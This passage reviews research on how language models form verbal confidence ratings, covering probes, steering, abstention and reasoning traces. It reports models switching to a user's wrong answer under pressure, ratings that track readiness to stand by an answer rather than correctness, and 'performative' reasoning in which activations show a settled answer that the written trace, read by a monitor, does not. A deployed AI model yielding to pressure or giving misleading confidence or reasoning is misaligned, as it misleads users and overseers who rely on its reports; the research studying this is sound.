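Earlier work pointed towards a first-order account. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, asked whether the parts of a network that produce an answer also produce the uncertainty about it. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 32 answers, then trained a probe on the activations just before the answer to predict the share of samples that were correct. They call the probe's output P(IK), for "probability that I know".

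They then disrupted the networks in several ways and compared the effect on the answer with the effect on the probe. In one test they blanked out the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", and restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time. In most models, how much this restored the probe's output predicted how much it restored the correct answer's probability, with an *R*² above 0.6. In another test they removed one attention block or MLP at a time. The two effects matched less closely here, with a median *R*² of 0.33, but the match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that on factual questions a model's representation of confidence may come mainly from the process of answering the question.

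The design makes some of this sharing likely, because the probe reads the final-layer vector at the last token before the answer, and the network computes the first answer token from that same vector. A component that changes the vector can easily change both the probe's output and that token.

The position also limits what we can conclude about ratings from this result, because it corresponds to the colon where interventions had no effect on Gemma's stated confidence. The same components could produce both the answer and the uncertainty that Teplica and colleagues found, even if the rating depends on an evaluation made after the answer. Zhao and colleagues, who traced the stated number, found that largely different components produce the rating and recall the answer. Teplica and colleagues suggest extending their analysis to stated uncertainty, which would allow a direct comparison.

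### Answer logits as a decision variable

A different challenge is that the first-order signal may be better than its critics assume. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the difference between the logits of two possible answers behaves like the sample *X* in the neuroscience models. In one task, they showed image-reading models pairs of noise patches and asked which had the higher contrast. The size of the contrast difference was an objective measure of the evidence.

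They looked for four signs. The model's choices should follow the evidence, and so should the logit difference. Among images with equally strong evidence, a larger logit difference should make a correct choice more likely. Finally, as the evidence gets stronger, the size of the logit difference should rise for correct choices and fall for errors (the folded-X pattern).

The fall looks odd at first, but it follows from how errors happen. Suppose the internal sample is the true evidence plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the system chooses correctly whenever the sample is positive:

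| Strength of evidence | Share correct | Average size of sample when correct | Average size of sample when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When the evidence is strong, only a large amount of contrary noise can push the sample across zero, and the sample rarely lands far past it. Errors on easy trials therefore have low confidence. Average confidence is about the same for correct answers and errors when the evidence is weakest, and the gap between them widens as the evidence gets stronger.

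A language model gives the same logits every time for the same image, so Kumaran and colleagues varied irrelevant details, such as the exact noise pattern, in place of random variation. All four signs appeared in Qwen 2.5 VL 7B on judgements of contrast, size and shape. For contrast, the logit difference predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the objective strength of the evidence. The folded X also appeared in Gemma 4 12B and Gemini Flash 3 on the tasks analysed for them. In Gemma 3 12B it appeared for size and shape, but for contrast the line for errors was flat.

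The folded X also appeared when Qwen answered from memory. When asked which of two cities has the larger population, Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time, but its logit difference still rose with the population ratio on correct answers and fell on wrong ones. On questions about blurred scenes of coloured objects, the logit difference predicted correctness but did not show the folded X. Kumaran and colleagues do not count this as a failure, because blur removes information without favouring either answer.

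The result shows that, on simple choices, a model could give quite informative ratings just by reading out how strongly it preferred its answer. It does not show that stated confidence is first-order. Fleming and Daw found that all three of their models produce the folded X in reported confidence, so finding the pattern does not show which model is right. Kumaran and colleagues measured logits in this study, not ratings, and they allow for a second evaluation on top of the decision signal. Evidence for a second evaluation has to go beyond what the strength of the model's preference can explain, and that preference must be measured properly.

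### One wording or one meaning

For open questions, the log-probability of the answer is a poor measure of preference because, as Teplica and colleagues point out, it also depends on the wording. The model's preference for a meaning is the total probability of every wording that expresses it:

$$P(\text{meaning}) = \sum_{s\, \in\, \text{equivalent wordings}} P(s \mid \text{question})$$

Suppose that on a question about hares, a model gives "form" a probability of 0.35, "a form" 0.30, "a hare's form" 0.15 and "burrow" 0.20. On a question about a river, it gives "Loire" 0.35, "Rhône" 0.35 and "Seine" 0.30. "Form" and "Loire" have the same log-probability, −1.05. But the first three hare answers mean the same thing, so the model puts 80% of its probability on that meaning and only 35% on the Loire. If the model's stated confidence reflected only the probability of each meaning, it should be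 much higher for "form" than for "Loire", and a regression of confidence on the answer's log-probability would count that difference as unexplained variance.

None of the six summaries adds up the probabilities of alternative wordings, so the 38 points could contain a good deal of first-order signal. The same objection applies to the finding that log-probability is uninformative among wrong answers, because differences in wording may have hidden how strongly the model preferred each wrong meaning.

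To estimate the distribution over meanings, researchers can group sampled answers that mean the same. Semantic entropy is then

$$H = -\sum_{C} P(C)\,\log P(C)$$

Here *C* runs over the groups. The hare question has an entropy of 0.50 and the river question 1.10. Entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so it would be the same if the model had answered "burrow". A fair test should therefore also include the share of samples that agree with the answer being evaluated.

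Some evidence suggests that these measures would explain part of the extra variance. Ji and colleagues found that semantic entropy explained about 35% of the variance in how much Llama 3.1 8B hedged on TriviaQA, whereas log-probabilities explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings on the same dataset. These figures are only loosely comparable because the models and the measures of stated uncertainty differ. On PopQA, semantic entropy explained almost none of the variance in hedging.

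The closest existing control is in the error-detection study. Kumaran and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and calculated the share that matched the true answer. They included this share in a regression with the stated confidence, the verdict and the log-probability. Adding the newline's activations still raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934 for predicting whether the second answer was correct. The 0.915 is far above the 0.475 for changed wrong answers, so this control evidently covers a broader set of questions, including many that the model answered correctly and did not change. It does not show that the 0.614 would remain as high with the share included.

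The share of correct samples also doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers its answer. If a model gives the wrong answer "burrow" 20 times out of 20, its share is zero, the same as for a model that gives 20 different wrong answers. A first-order rating should be higher for the first model, which strongly prefers its answer, than for the second, which has almost no preference.

Kumaran and colleagues add that the probe for the verdict and the probe for the share of correct samples are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.007. They read this as evidence that the two signals are independent. But Gemma's vectors have 5,376 entries, and the cosine similarity of two random directions in a space that large typically has a magnitude of around 0.01. Perpendicular probes can also make nearly the same predictions, so comparing their predictions would be more informative than comparing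 their weights.

A better test would repeat the variance partitioning with semantic entropy and the share of agreeing samples added to the six log-probability summaries. It would need many samples, because with only 20, the estimate of a share near one half has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and that noise would make the share look less important than it is. With 100 samples, the error falls to 5 points. If the activations then explained little additional variance, the rating would mostly reflect the model's preference between meanings. If they still added about 30 percentage points, that explanation would fail, and the next step would be to check whether the remaining part of the rating predicts correctness.

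Questions with two fixed options avoid the problem of wording. The logit difference between "A" and "B" directly measures the model's preference, as long as researchers swap the letters to cancel out any bias towards one of them. They could then ask the model to rate its confidence in each choice, and compare choices with the same logit difference. If the correct choices received higher ratings than the incorrect ones, the ratings would contain information about correctness that the model had not used in choosing.

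## Whether the rating tracks correctness or readiness to stand by the answer

Kumaran used multiple-choice questions to compare four models' confidence ratings with their preferences among fixed options. He removed the part of each rating that the probability of the chosen option could explain. The rest predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer or withdraw it, but not whether the answer was correct.

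A rating of "90% likely to be correct" may therefore depend partly on how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Readiness and correctness usually go together, because a model is more likely to withdraw an answer it has assessed as wrong. To tell which one the rating tracks, researchers need cases where the model stands by a wrong answer or withdraws a correct one.

### Predicting the decision and predicting the truth

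Kumaran used three separate prompts. In the first, the model answers a question. In the second, it sees the question and its answer and gives a rating, without being told that it may withdraw the answer. In the third, it sees both again and must either give the answer to a user or abstain. The third prompt includes a warning that some questions have no correct option and that "it's better to be safe than sorry", which a neutral version omits. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and from a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

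For each answer, Kumaran also calculated the probability the model gave to the option it chose, after rescaling the logits so that these probabilities roughly matched accuracy on other questions. This option probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ten-class rating did in every case:

| Model | SimpleQA: rating | SimpleQA: option probability | MMLU-Pro: rating | MMLU-Pro: option probability |
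|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.623 | 0.597 | 0.671 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.660 | 0.637 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.742 | 0.615 | 0.728 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.734 | 0.645 | 0.714 |

The figures are AUROCs for correctness. The ratings did better at predicting the model's own later decision, and Kumaran measures the difference as the decision-truth gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

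The gap averaged +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, some of which used reasoning models. For the option probability, the average over 23 combinations was indistinguishable from zero. The 46 combinations reuse the same eight model configurations and many of the same questions, so they amount to far fewer than 46 independent results. Still, the ten-class rating had a positive gap in all eight combinations in the table, from +0.05 to +0.26.

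A positive gap doesn't by itself show that the rating tracks anything other than correctness. Suppose a model's ratings are perfectly calibrated, with half its answers rated 90% and half rated 50%, and it abstains whenever the rating is 50%. The rating then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1, but it predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.74, because half of the answers rated 50% are right and a tenth of those rated 90% are wrong. The gap is 0.26, as large as any of the eight in the table.

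### Added commitment or shared error

Kumaran recognises this problem and compares two accounts of the rating, one in which it is a signal of correctness plus noise, and one in which it is a signal of correctness plus a separate commitment component unrelated to correctness. Both accounts produce a positive gap, because in each the model abstains when the rating falls below a threshold.

To distinguish them, he uses the option probability as a stand-in for the signal of correctness and fits

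$$\text{rating} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{option probability} + \varepsilon$$

The residual ε is the part of the rating that the option probability does not explain. He also ran the regression in the other direction. The median results over the eight combinations were:

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, with the option probability removed | 0.49 | 0.64 |
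| Option probability, with the rating removed | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Kumaran reasons that noise would predict neither abstention nor correctness, and concludes that the rating contains a commitment component. But if the model abstains by comparing a noisy rating with a threshold, noise that lowers the rating also makes abstention more likely. Suppose the signal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, and the threshold is at the average rating. The noise alone would then predict abstention with an AUROC of 0.83, and correctness no better than chance. The residual results therefore fit both the noise account and the commitment account as he describes them.

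The results do count against noise that affects only how the rating is reported, such as an arbitrary choice between "Likely" and "Highly likely". Something besides the option probability influences both the rating and the later decision, but it does not help predict correctness. It could be a disposition to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness, since a model that falsely recognises an answer would rate it highly and stand by it. Kumaran notes that an internal estimate can count as confidence without being well calibrated.

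The finding may not extend to open questions, where Gemma 3's yes-or-no judgments of its own answers seemed to reflect information about correctness beyond the answer's log-probability. When the options are listed, the model can compare them before it answers. The option probability already reflects that comparison, so judging the answer afterward adds less information.

### The coming decision in the activations

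Kumaran also looked for the decision in the activations just after the answer, where interventions on Gemma 3 had changed the rating. In Gemma 4, this position is the marker that ends the turn. He trained one probe on these activations, from before the model had seen the abstention prompt, to predict the later decision and another to predict correctness. The decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 and the correctness probe about 0.66. In Gemma 3, the figures were 0.95 and 0.64.

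The decision signal looks almost like a choice already made. When Kumaran projected the Gemma 4 activations onto the decision probe's direction, they formed two clusters. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained.

The gap between the decision probe's 0.94 and the correctness probe's 0.66 is hard to interpret because the highest achievable score differs between the two tasks. The software always picked the most probable token, so the decision is a fixed function of the question, the answer and the abstention prompt, and a good enough probe could predict it almost perfectly. Correctness is harder to predict because it depends on facts the model may not have. Gemma 4's option probability also had an AUROC of 0.66 on the same SimpleQA questions, so the correctness probe may have captured most of the available information.

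It is also unclear whether the decision signal arises after the answer. The decision probe's AUROC was only 0.68 at the last token of the question, which Kumaran takes as evidence that the signal emerges largely after the model has answered. But the list of options comes between the question and the answer, so reading the options could account for much of the later rise in AUROC. An earlier study of abstention, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), found that activations at the colon before the answer explained 39% of the variance in Gemma 3's ratings, while those at the last token of the question explained almost none.

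To test whether the state has any effect, Kumaran built one direction from answers with high and low ratings and another from answers with high and low option probabilities. He subtracted from the rating direction whatever it shared with the option-probability direction:

$$v_{\text{rating only}} = v_{\text{rating}} - \left(v_{\text{rating}} \cdot \hat{v}_{\text{option}}\right)\hat{v}_{\text{option}}$$

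The hat marks a vector of length 1. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Steering along the option-probability direction, with the rating direction removed, also changed how often the model abstained.

The rating and the decision whether to abstain therefore share something that the option-probability direction doesn't capture, and this shared information can change the decision. Kumaran took the directions from the post-answer position but applied them at the last token of the abstention prompt, just before the model chose. The test shows that the direction can influence the choice there, but not that the model normally carries this information forward from the post-answer position.

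### What perpendicular directions show

The weight vectors of the decision and correctness probes in Gemma 4 were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. Miao and Ungar had found the same relation between accuracy and the rating itself. In the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, one probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly (*R*² = 0.55), and another predicted its stated confidence (*R*² = 0.85). The cosine similarity of the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model's activations contain the information needed for an accurate rating, but the model doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

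The *R*² of 0.55 does show that information about accuracy is available. The small cosine is much weaker evidence that the rating ignores it, because a probe's weights also depend on what the probe has to cancel out. Suppose activations have two entries. A signal *s* measures how well the model knows the answer, and *n* is something irrelevant, such as the length of the question. Under two different prompts, *s* appears in the first entry in the same way, but *n* does not:

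| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (*s* + *n*, *n*) | (*s* − *n*, *n*) |
| Weights that recover *s* | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Question with *s* = 2, *n* = 1 | (3, 1), so 3 − 1 = 2 | (1, 1), so 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Question with *s* = −1, *n* = 2 | (1, 2), so 1 − 2 = −1 | (−3, 2), so −3 + 2 = −1 |

The cosine similarity of the two weight vectors is

$$\frac{(1)(1) + (-1)(1)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0$$

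Both probes recover the same signal perfectly, even though their weights are at right angles. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) makes the general point that such distractors largely determine the direction of a linear model's weights. This matters here because Miao and Ungar trained the accuracy probe on prompts that asked only for a solution and the confidence probe on prompts that asked only for a rating.

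Comparing averages avoids this problem. If *n* has the same average among high-*s* and low-*s* questions, the difference between the two groups lies along (1, 0) under both prompts, and the cosine similarity is 1. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a probe's direction matches the difference between averages only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. The difference between averages is also more stable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each of its probes five times on overlapping sets of questions. The least similar pair of weight vectors typically had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the differences between averages.

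Miao and Ungar also calculated differences between averages, and the resulting confidence and accuracy directions are related. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine similarity between them reached +0.26. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost never be that closely aligned. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity was negative at every layer and reached −0.63. They call this reversal the reasoning contamination effect, and suggest that signs of effort on hard problems inflate the rating.

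Written reasoning cannot have caused the reversal, because the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any. At most, the model was preparing to reason. The prompts also differ in that one ends at "Confidence:", so the model writes the rating next, while the other ends with instructions for the solution. The extreme values also come from different layers, +0.26 from layer 21 and −0.63 from layer 15.

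A negative cosine could also result from poor ratings alone. If the model gave higher ratings to questions it more often got wrong, the average activation for highly rated questions would tend to resemble the average for low-accuracy questions. The two directions would then be roughly opposite, even if the network had no mechanism linking high confidence to low accuracy.

The paper's best evidence for separate signals comes from a different test, which predicts accuracy and confidence from the same activations. When Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its *R*². When they instead removed the ten that best predicted confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. Most of what predicts the rating is therefore not linear information about accuracy. However, the accuracy signal was weaker in this analysis, and the part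 unique to it explained only 17% to 28% of the variance.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the ratings. For each question, the probe estimated the chance of a correct answer, and they chose the steering strength that should produce a rating at that level. On the MATH dataset, this reduced the ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral 7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. Because the steering differs from question to question, it can add information to the ratings, unlike the uniform steering of Zhao and colleagues. But this information comes from a probe trained on the model's results, so the improvement doesn't show that the model can use the information without the probe.

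The directions for two measures can also be close even when the measures often disagree about individual answers. In Gemma 3, Kumaran found a cosine similarity of about 0.80 between the directions for the rating and the option probability, both calculated from averages. In Gemma 4, it was 0.35 to 0.48. Kumaran squares the cosine to measure shared variance, which gives about 64% for Gemma 3 and 12% to 23% for Gemma 4. Yet on SimpleQA, the correlation between ratings and option probabilities was only 0.32 in Gemma 3 and 0.18 in Gemma 4. Two models are too few to show whether newer models separate the signals more.

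### Acting on confidence

If confidence guides what a model does, changing it should change how often the model abstains. In their earlier study, Kumaran and colleagues first gave four models multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain, then repeated the questions with one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its option probability from the first round predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about 77%.

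They then steered Gemma 3 along a direction from low to high confidence. At the strongest settings, the model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. Using mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it might take, they attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to answering and 26% to a change in the rule for abstaining.

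That division depends on what they count as confidence. They measure it as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstain option's probability. The software picks the most probable option, so the model abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than every answer. This makes the measure close to a graded version of the decision to answer or abstain. They also built the steering direction by contrasting questions with large and small differences between these two probabilities. The experiment shows that the direction controls whether Gemma answers, but it could be called "willingness to answer" as accurately as "confidence".

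In a final round, Kumaran and colleagues instructed the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its original option probability still helped predict when it would abstain. Even at an option probability of 80%, it had a 50% chance of abstaining when the threshold was about 46%. Gemma 3 mostly did not follow the original instruction, so they tested 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, it abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and they used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate.

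In all four models, the stated ratings helped predict abstention even after accounting for the option probability, although they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran later examined this pattern in more detail.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models act on their confidence when mistakes become more costly. They told ten models from 2025 that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose λ points and abstaining would earn nothing. If *c* is the probability that the answer is correct, answering pays on average when

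$$c - \lambda(1 - c) \geq 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer if it is at least 50% confident. The threshold rises to 91% with a penalty of 10 and 99% with a penalty of 100.

As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models' behaviour and stated confidence hardly changed, and the models continued to answer most of the questions. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then applied the formula to the models' own ratings. On 128 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score, divided by 1 + λ, from −0.688 to −0.004. Some of that gain doesn't depend on the ratings distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, because a model with an average rating of 51% should abstain on nearly everything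 when the threshold is above 90%.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Kumaran and colleagues found that, under a given prompt, a model is more likely to abstain when its confidence is low. Wang and colleagues found that models don't work out that a larger penalty calls for a stricter threshold. These findings could both be true of a model that compares a confidence signal with a threshold, if wording such as "better to be safe than sorry" affects the threshold more than a payoff does. The studies also used different models and tasks, and many of Wang and colleagues' questions were much harder.

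Changing the penalty could in principle show whether the rating tracks correctness or readiness to stand by the answer. A larger penalty gives a model a reason to withdraw its answer but doesn't make the answer less likely to be correct. The rating should therefore stay the same if it tracks correctness and fall if it tracks readiness. The ratings stayed the same, but so did the rate of abstention, so readiness had not changed and the result is consistent with either explanation.

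When Kumaran removed the warning from his abstention prompt, GPT-4o abstained on 34.6% of SimpleQA questions, down from 72.2%. If researchers asked for the rating after each version of the prompt, they could see whether it changed along with the decision to abstain. If it didn't, the rating would at most reflect one input to that decision, and the threshold for abstaining would be set separately.

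### Signals that separate in conversation

A conversation can also pull the different measures apart. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen 2.5 7B 200 trivia questions and then sent one of several follow-up messages. Tran tracked the stated confidence, the average probability of the answer tokens, and a probe trained to predict correctness from the first answers and left unchanged afterwards. A fourth measure, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true or false. The average changes after the second message were:

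| The user | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees with the answer | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and offers a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and offers the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence fell even when the user agreed or when the user's correction raised the model's accuracy. Token probability rose when the model repeated itself. The size and direction of some changes are specific to this model. No other model family showed the drop in stated confidence after all four messages.

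Tran concludes that the probe tracks the model's commitment to an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. When the user asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.38. It also rose when the model switched to the right answer. On questions left out of the probe's training, the rise on repeated errors was 0.32 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, but the result did not hold in four other models. Tran ran no interventions and turned to this analysis after the study's two original hypotheses had failed.

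When the user persuaded the model to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, P(True) fell by about 0.85 on average. The model gave the user's answer, but when asked directly whether that answer was true, it assigned a low probability. After these persuasion attempts, P(True) still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.862, while the probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.848 to 0.649.

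Giving an answer, keeping it under pressure and judging it true seem to depend on signals that only partly overlap. In Kumaran's experiment, the stated rating tracked the model's decision to stand by its answer. In Tran's, the stated rating fell while the model repeated its answer, and the output of a probe trained on correctness rose.

### If the report tracks something else

A report can track an internal state reliably and still mislead if it names a different one. Suppose the rating perfectly reported whether the model would later stand by its answer. Kumaran's data show how useful that would be as a guide to correctness:

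| Model, SimpleQA | Stands by right answers | Stands by wrong answers | AUROC of a perfect report of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.9% | 83.1% | 0.514 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 15.4% | 0.598 |

The last column is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares. Even a perfect report of Gemma 4's readiness to stand by an answer would be almost useless for predicting whether the answer was right, because the model stands by its right and wrong answers nearly equally often. The actual ratings were not much better, at 0.533 for Gemma 4 and 0.587 for GPT-4o.

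A rating that tracks readiness to stand by an answer, rather than correctness, could still help predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will withdraw the answer if given the chance. It would be a poor basis for deciding which answers a person should check, because the model would also give high ratings to wrong answers it would stand by.

Asking the model again in a different way may not help either. If the rating, a yes-or-no verdict and the decision to abstain all depend on one shared state, they will tend to agree whether or not the answer is right, so their agreement would not be independent evidence that the answer is correct.

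How to fix an inaccurate confidence rating depends on what the rating tracks. If it accurately reflects a wrong estimate of correctness, the estimate itself has to improve. If a better estimate exists elsewhere in the activations, as Miao and Ungar argue, training could teach the model to use it. If the rating reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer, training would have to tie that readiness more closely to correctness or base the rating on something else.

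## Reasoning models: when the evaluation is partly written out

Most of the experiments so far kept the model from reasoning in writing before it gave a rating. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought, or trace, before they answer, and the trace often contains doubts and alternatives. For example, a model asked for the name of a hare's nest might write that "burrow" sounds possible but applies to rabbits, and then settle on "form". The pass that produces the rating can draw on this text, so part of the evaluation may be readable in the transcript.

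The network processes its own transcript only through activations, so activations are involved even when a confidence rating depends only on wording that any reader can see. The network also computes things about the trace that don't appear in the text, such as how close it came to choosing "burrow". A rating might require special access to the model's internals only if it depends on these unwritten computations.

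Reasoning also changes what a confidence rating refers to. *CALIBER* treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether this answer is right. It therefore trains the earlier rating on the results of a group of attempts and the later one on the result of the single attempt.

### The post-answer position in Magistral Small

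Kumaran and colleagues repeated several of their interventions on Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral AI with 24 billion parameters and 40 layers. The model first reasoned through about 5,000 TriviaQA questions. The researchers then pasted each reasoning trace and answer into a second prompt and asked the model to choose one of the ten verbal ratings without further reasoning.

The restoration test on Magistral scrambled the question, the trace and the answer. Restoring the vector at the newline after the answer brought back much of the lost confidence, while restoring the one at the next token had no effect. This test is stricter than the one on Gemma, which left the question intact, so later layers could have combined it with the restored vector. In Magistral, the restored newline was the only place left with information about the question or the response.

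Swapping activations between questions also moved the ratings towards the donor question's, but ablating the newline had no more effect than ablating the token after it. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this null result to redundant copies of the information in the reasoning trace. Probes trained at ten points along the trace predicted the rating better towards the end, and the probe at the last token did about as well as the one at the newline.

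That explanation is plausible, but the probe results don't show that the confidence built up through written reasoning. In the example Kumaran and colleagues give, the last sentence of the trace already contains the answer, "form". The full stop after it is therefore also a post-answer position, and the network may evaluate the answer there as it does at the newline. Ablating both positions together would test the redundancy explanation directly. In Gemma's yes-or-no verdicts, such a double ablation revealed a contribution from the newline that a single ablation had missed.

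About 92% of Magistral's ratings were "Almost certain", which limits all three tests in different ways:

- The restoration test used highly rated answers, so the rating to be recovered was nearly always the same. A newline vector that signalled only that a normal response had come before it might have been enough.
- The swap test used 400 low-confidence recipients, but only about 400 of the 4,998 ratings fell below the top class. Unless Kumaran and colleagues reused answers, the low group must include nearly all of these, up to "Highly likely".
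- In the ablation test, half of the 400 answers came from the top of the scale, where a model that favours "Almost certain" may well repeat it whatever happens at the newline. The other half came from the lowest ratings, and ablating the report position did disrupt the output, so the skew alone doesn't explain the null result.

The swap worked mainly when a doubtful answer received the vector of a confident one. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that highly rated answers were too close to the top of the scale, but that would stop their ratings from rising, not from falling. Perhaps the logit of "Almost certain" was so much higher than the others that replacing one vector could not change the rating. The Magistral results show that the newline can influence a rating after written reasoning, but not that the model normally relies on it.

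### Ratings that another model can reconstruct

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked whether a model can read off its uncertainty directly or has to write out the alternatives first. They tested DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, on 270 open-ended questions. They controlled the length of the reasoning trace by adding "Wait," to make the model continue if it stopped too soon, and by closing the trace when the token budget ran out. The model then gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage.

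| Questions | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | None | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| All 270 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Fact retrieval | None | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Fact retrieval | 200 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | None | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The results for fact retrieval are the most informative. Reasoning barely changed the model's accuracy on these questions, but its confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Across all questions, the improvement came mostly from lower confidence in wrong answers, which fell to an average of about 80%, while confidence in right answers stayed near 95%.

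Podolak and Verma then gave the traces to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini. It listed the candidate answers in each trace and estimated which one DeepSeek would give. The entropy of those estimates was its uncertainty score. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this score predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own ratings.

DeepSeek's AUROC of 0.851 is not strong evidence that it can inspect its own internal state, because GPT-4o-mini did almost as well without seeing DeepSeek's activations. DeepSeek could have arrived at its ratings in a similar way, by noticing how often the trace went back and forth between answers. The prompt made this easier by instructing the model to reason about its confidence as well as its answer. In one published trace, the model writes that its confidence is high and then gives a rating of 95%.

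Podolak and Verma's results don't establish their conclusion that the model has no uncertainty signal it can access without writing. They did not examine activations, and Cacioli's probe of Gemma 3 4B showed that a poor confidence rating doesn't mean the activations lack the information. Their model's ratings on fact retrieval were also well above chance without any reasoning.

DeepSeek's ratings also match the reader's entropy less closely than the AUROCs suggest. The rank correlation between them was 0.57 in absolute value, which corresponds to about a third of the variance. Two scores can predict errors equally well while relying on partly different information. If adding DeepSeek's rating to the reader's score improved the prediction, the rating would contain information that GPT-4o-mini had not extracted from the trace. The reader may also have used its own knowledge to judge how hard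 a question was, since traces usually restate the question.

Doubts in the written reasoning also have causes inside the network. The software inserted "Wait,", but the model's activations determined whether it then raised another answer or repeated its first one. An internal evaluation could therefore affect the written reasoning, which could then affect the confidence rating.

### Answers that probes can read before the text gives them

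In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for information that a model has but has not yet written. They studied two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires multi-step, graduate-level reasoning.

They cut each trace off at many points and predicted the model's final answer in three ways. An attention probe combined activations from the text so far, using learned weights to favor some positions over others. In forced answering, the model had to choose an option immediately. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and named the answer the trace pointed to, or gave none if the trace had not yet committed to one.

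On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could identify an answer. Averaged over all positions, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 was 88% accurate. A probe limited to a single token's activations reached only 32%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%, about chance. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

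Boppana and colleagues summarise the contrast by comparing how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy improved over the trace. A score of zero means that both improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, while GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227. They call a trace performative if the model keeps deliberating in writing after its activations indicate a settled answer.

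The comparison somewhat overstates how much the text leaves out, because the monitor was instructed not to solve the question itself and to give no answer when in doubt. A monitor allowed to use its own knowledge could guess many of the easier answers from the question alone. Still, forced answering shows that the model can use the early information, which a probe alone could not establish.

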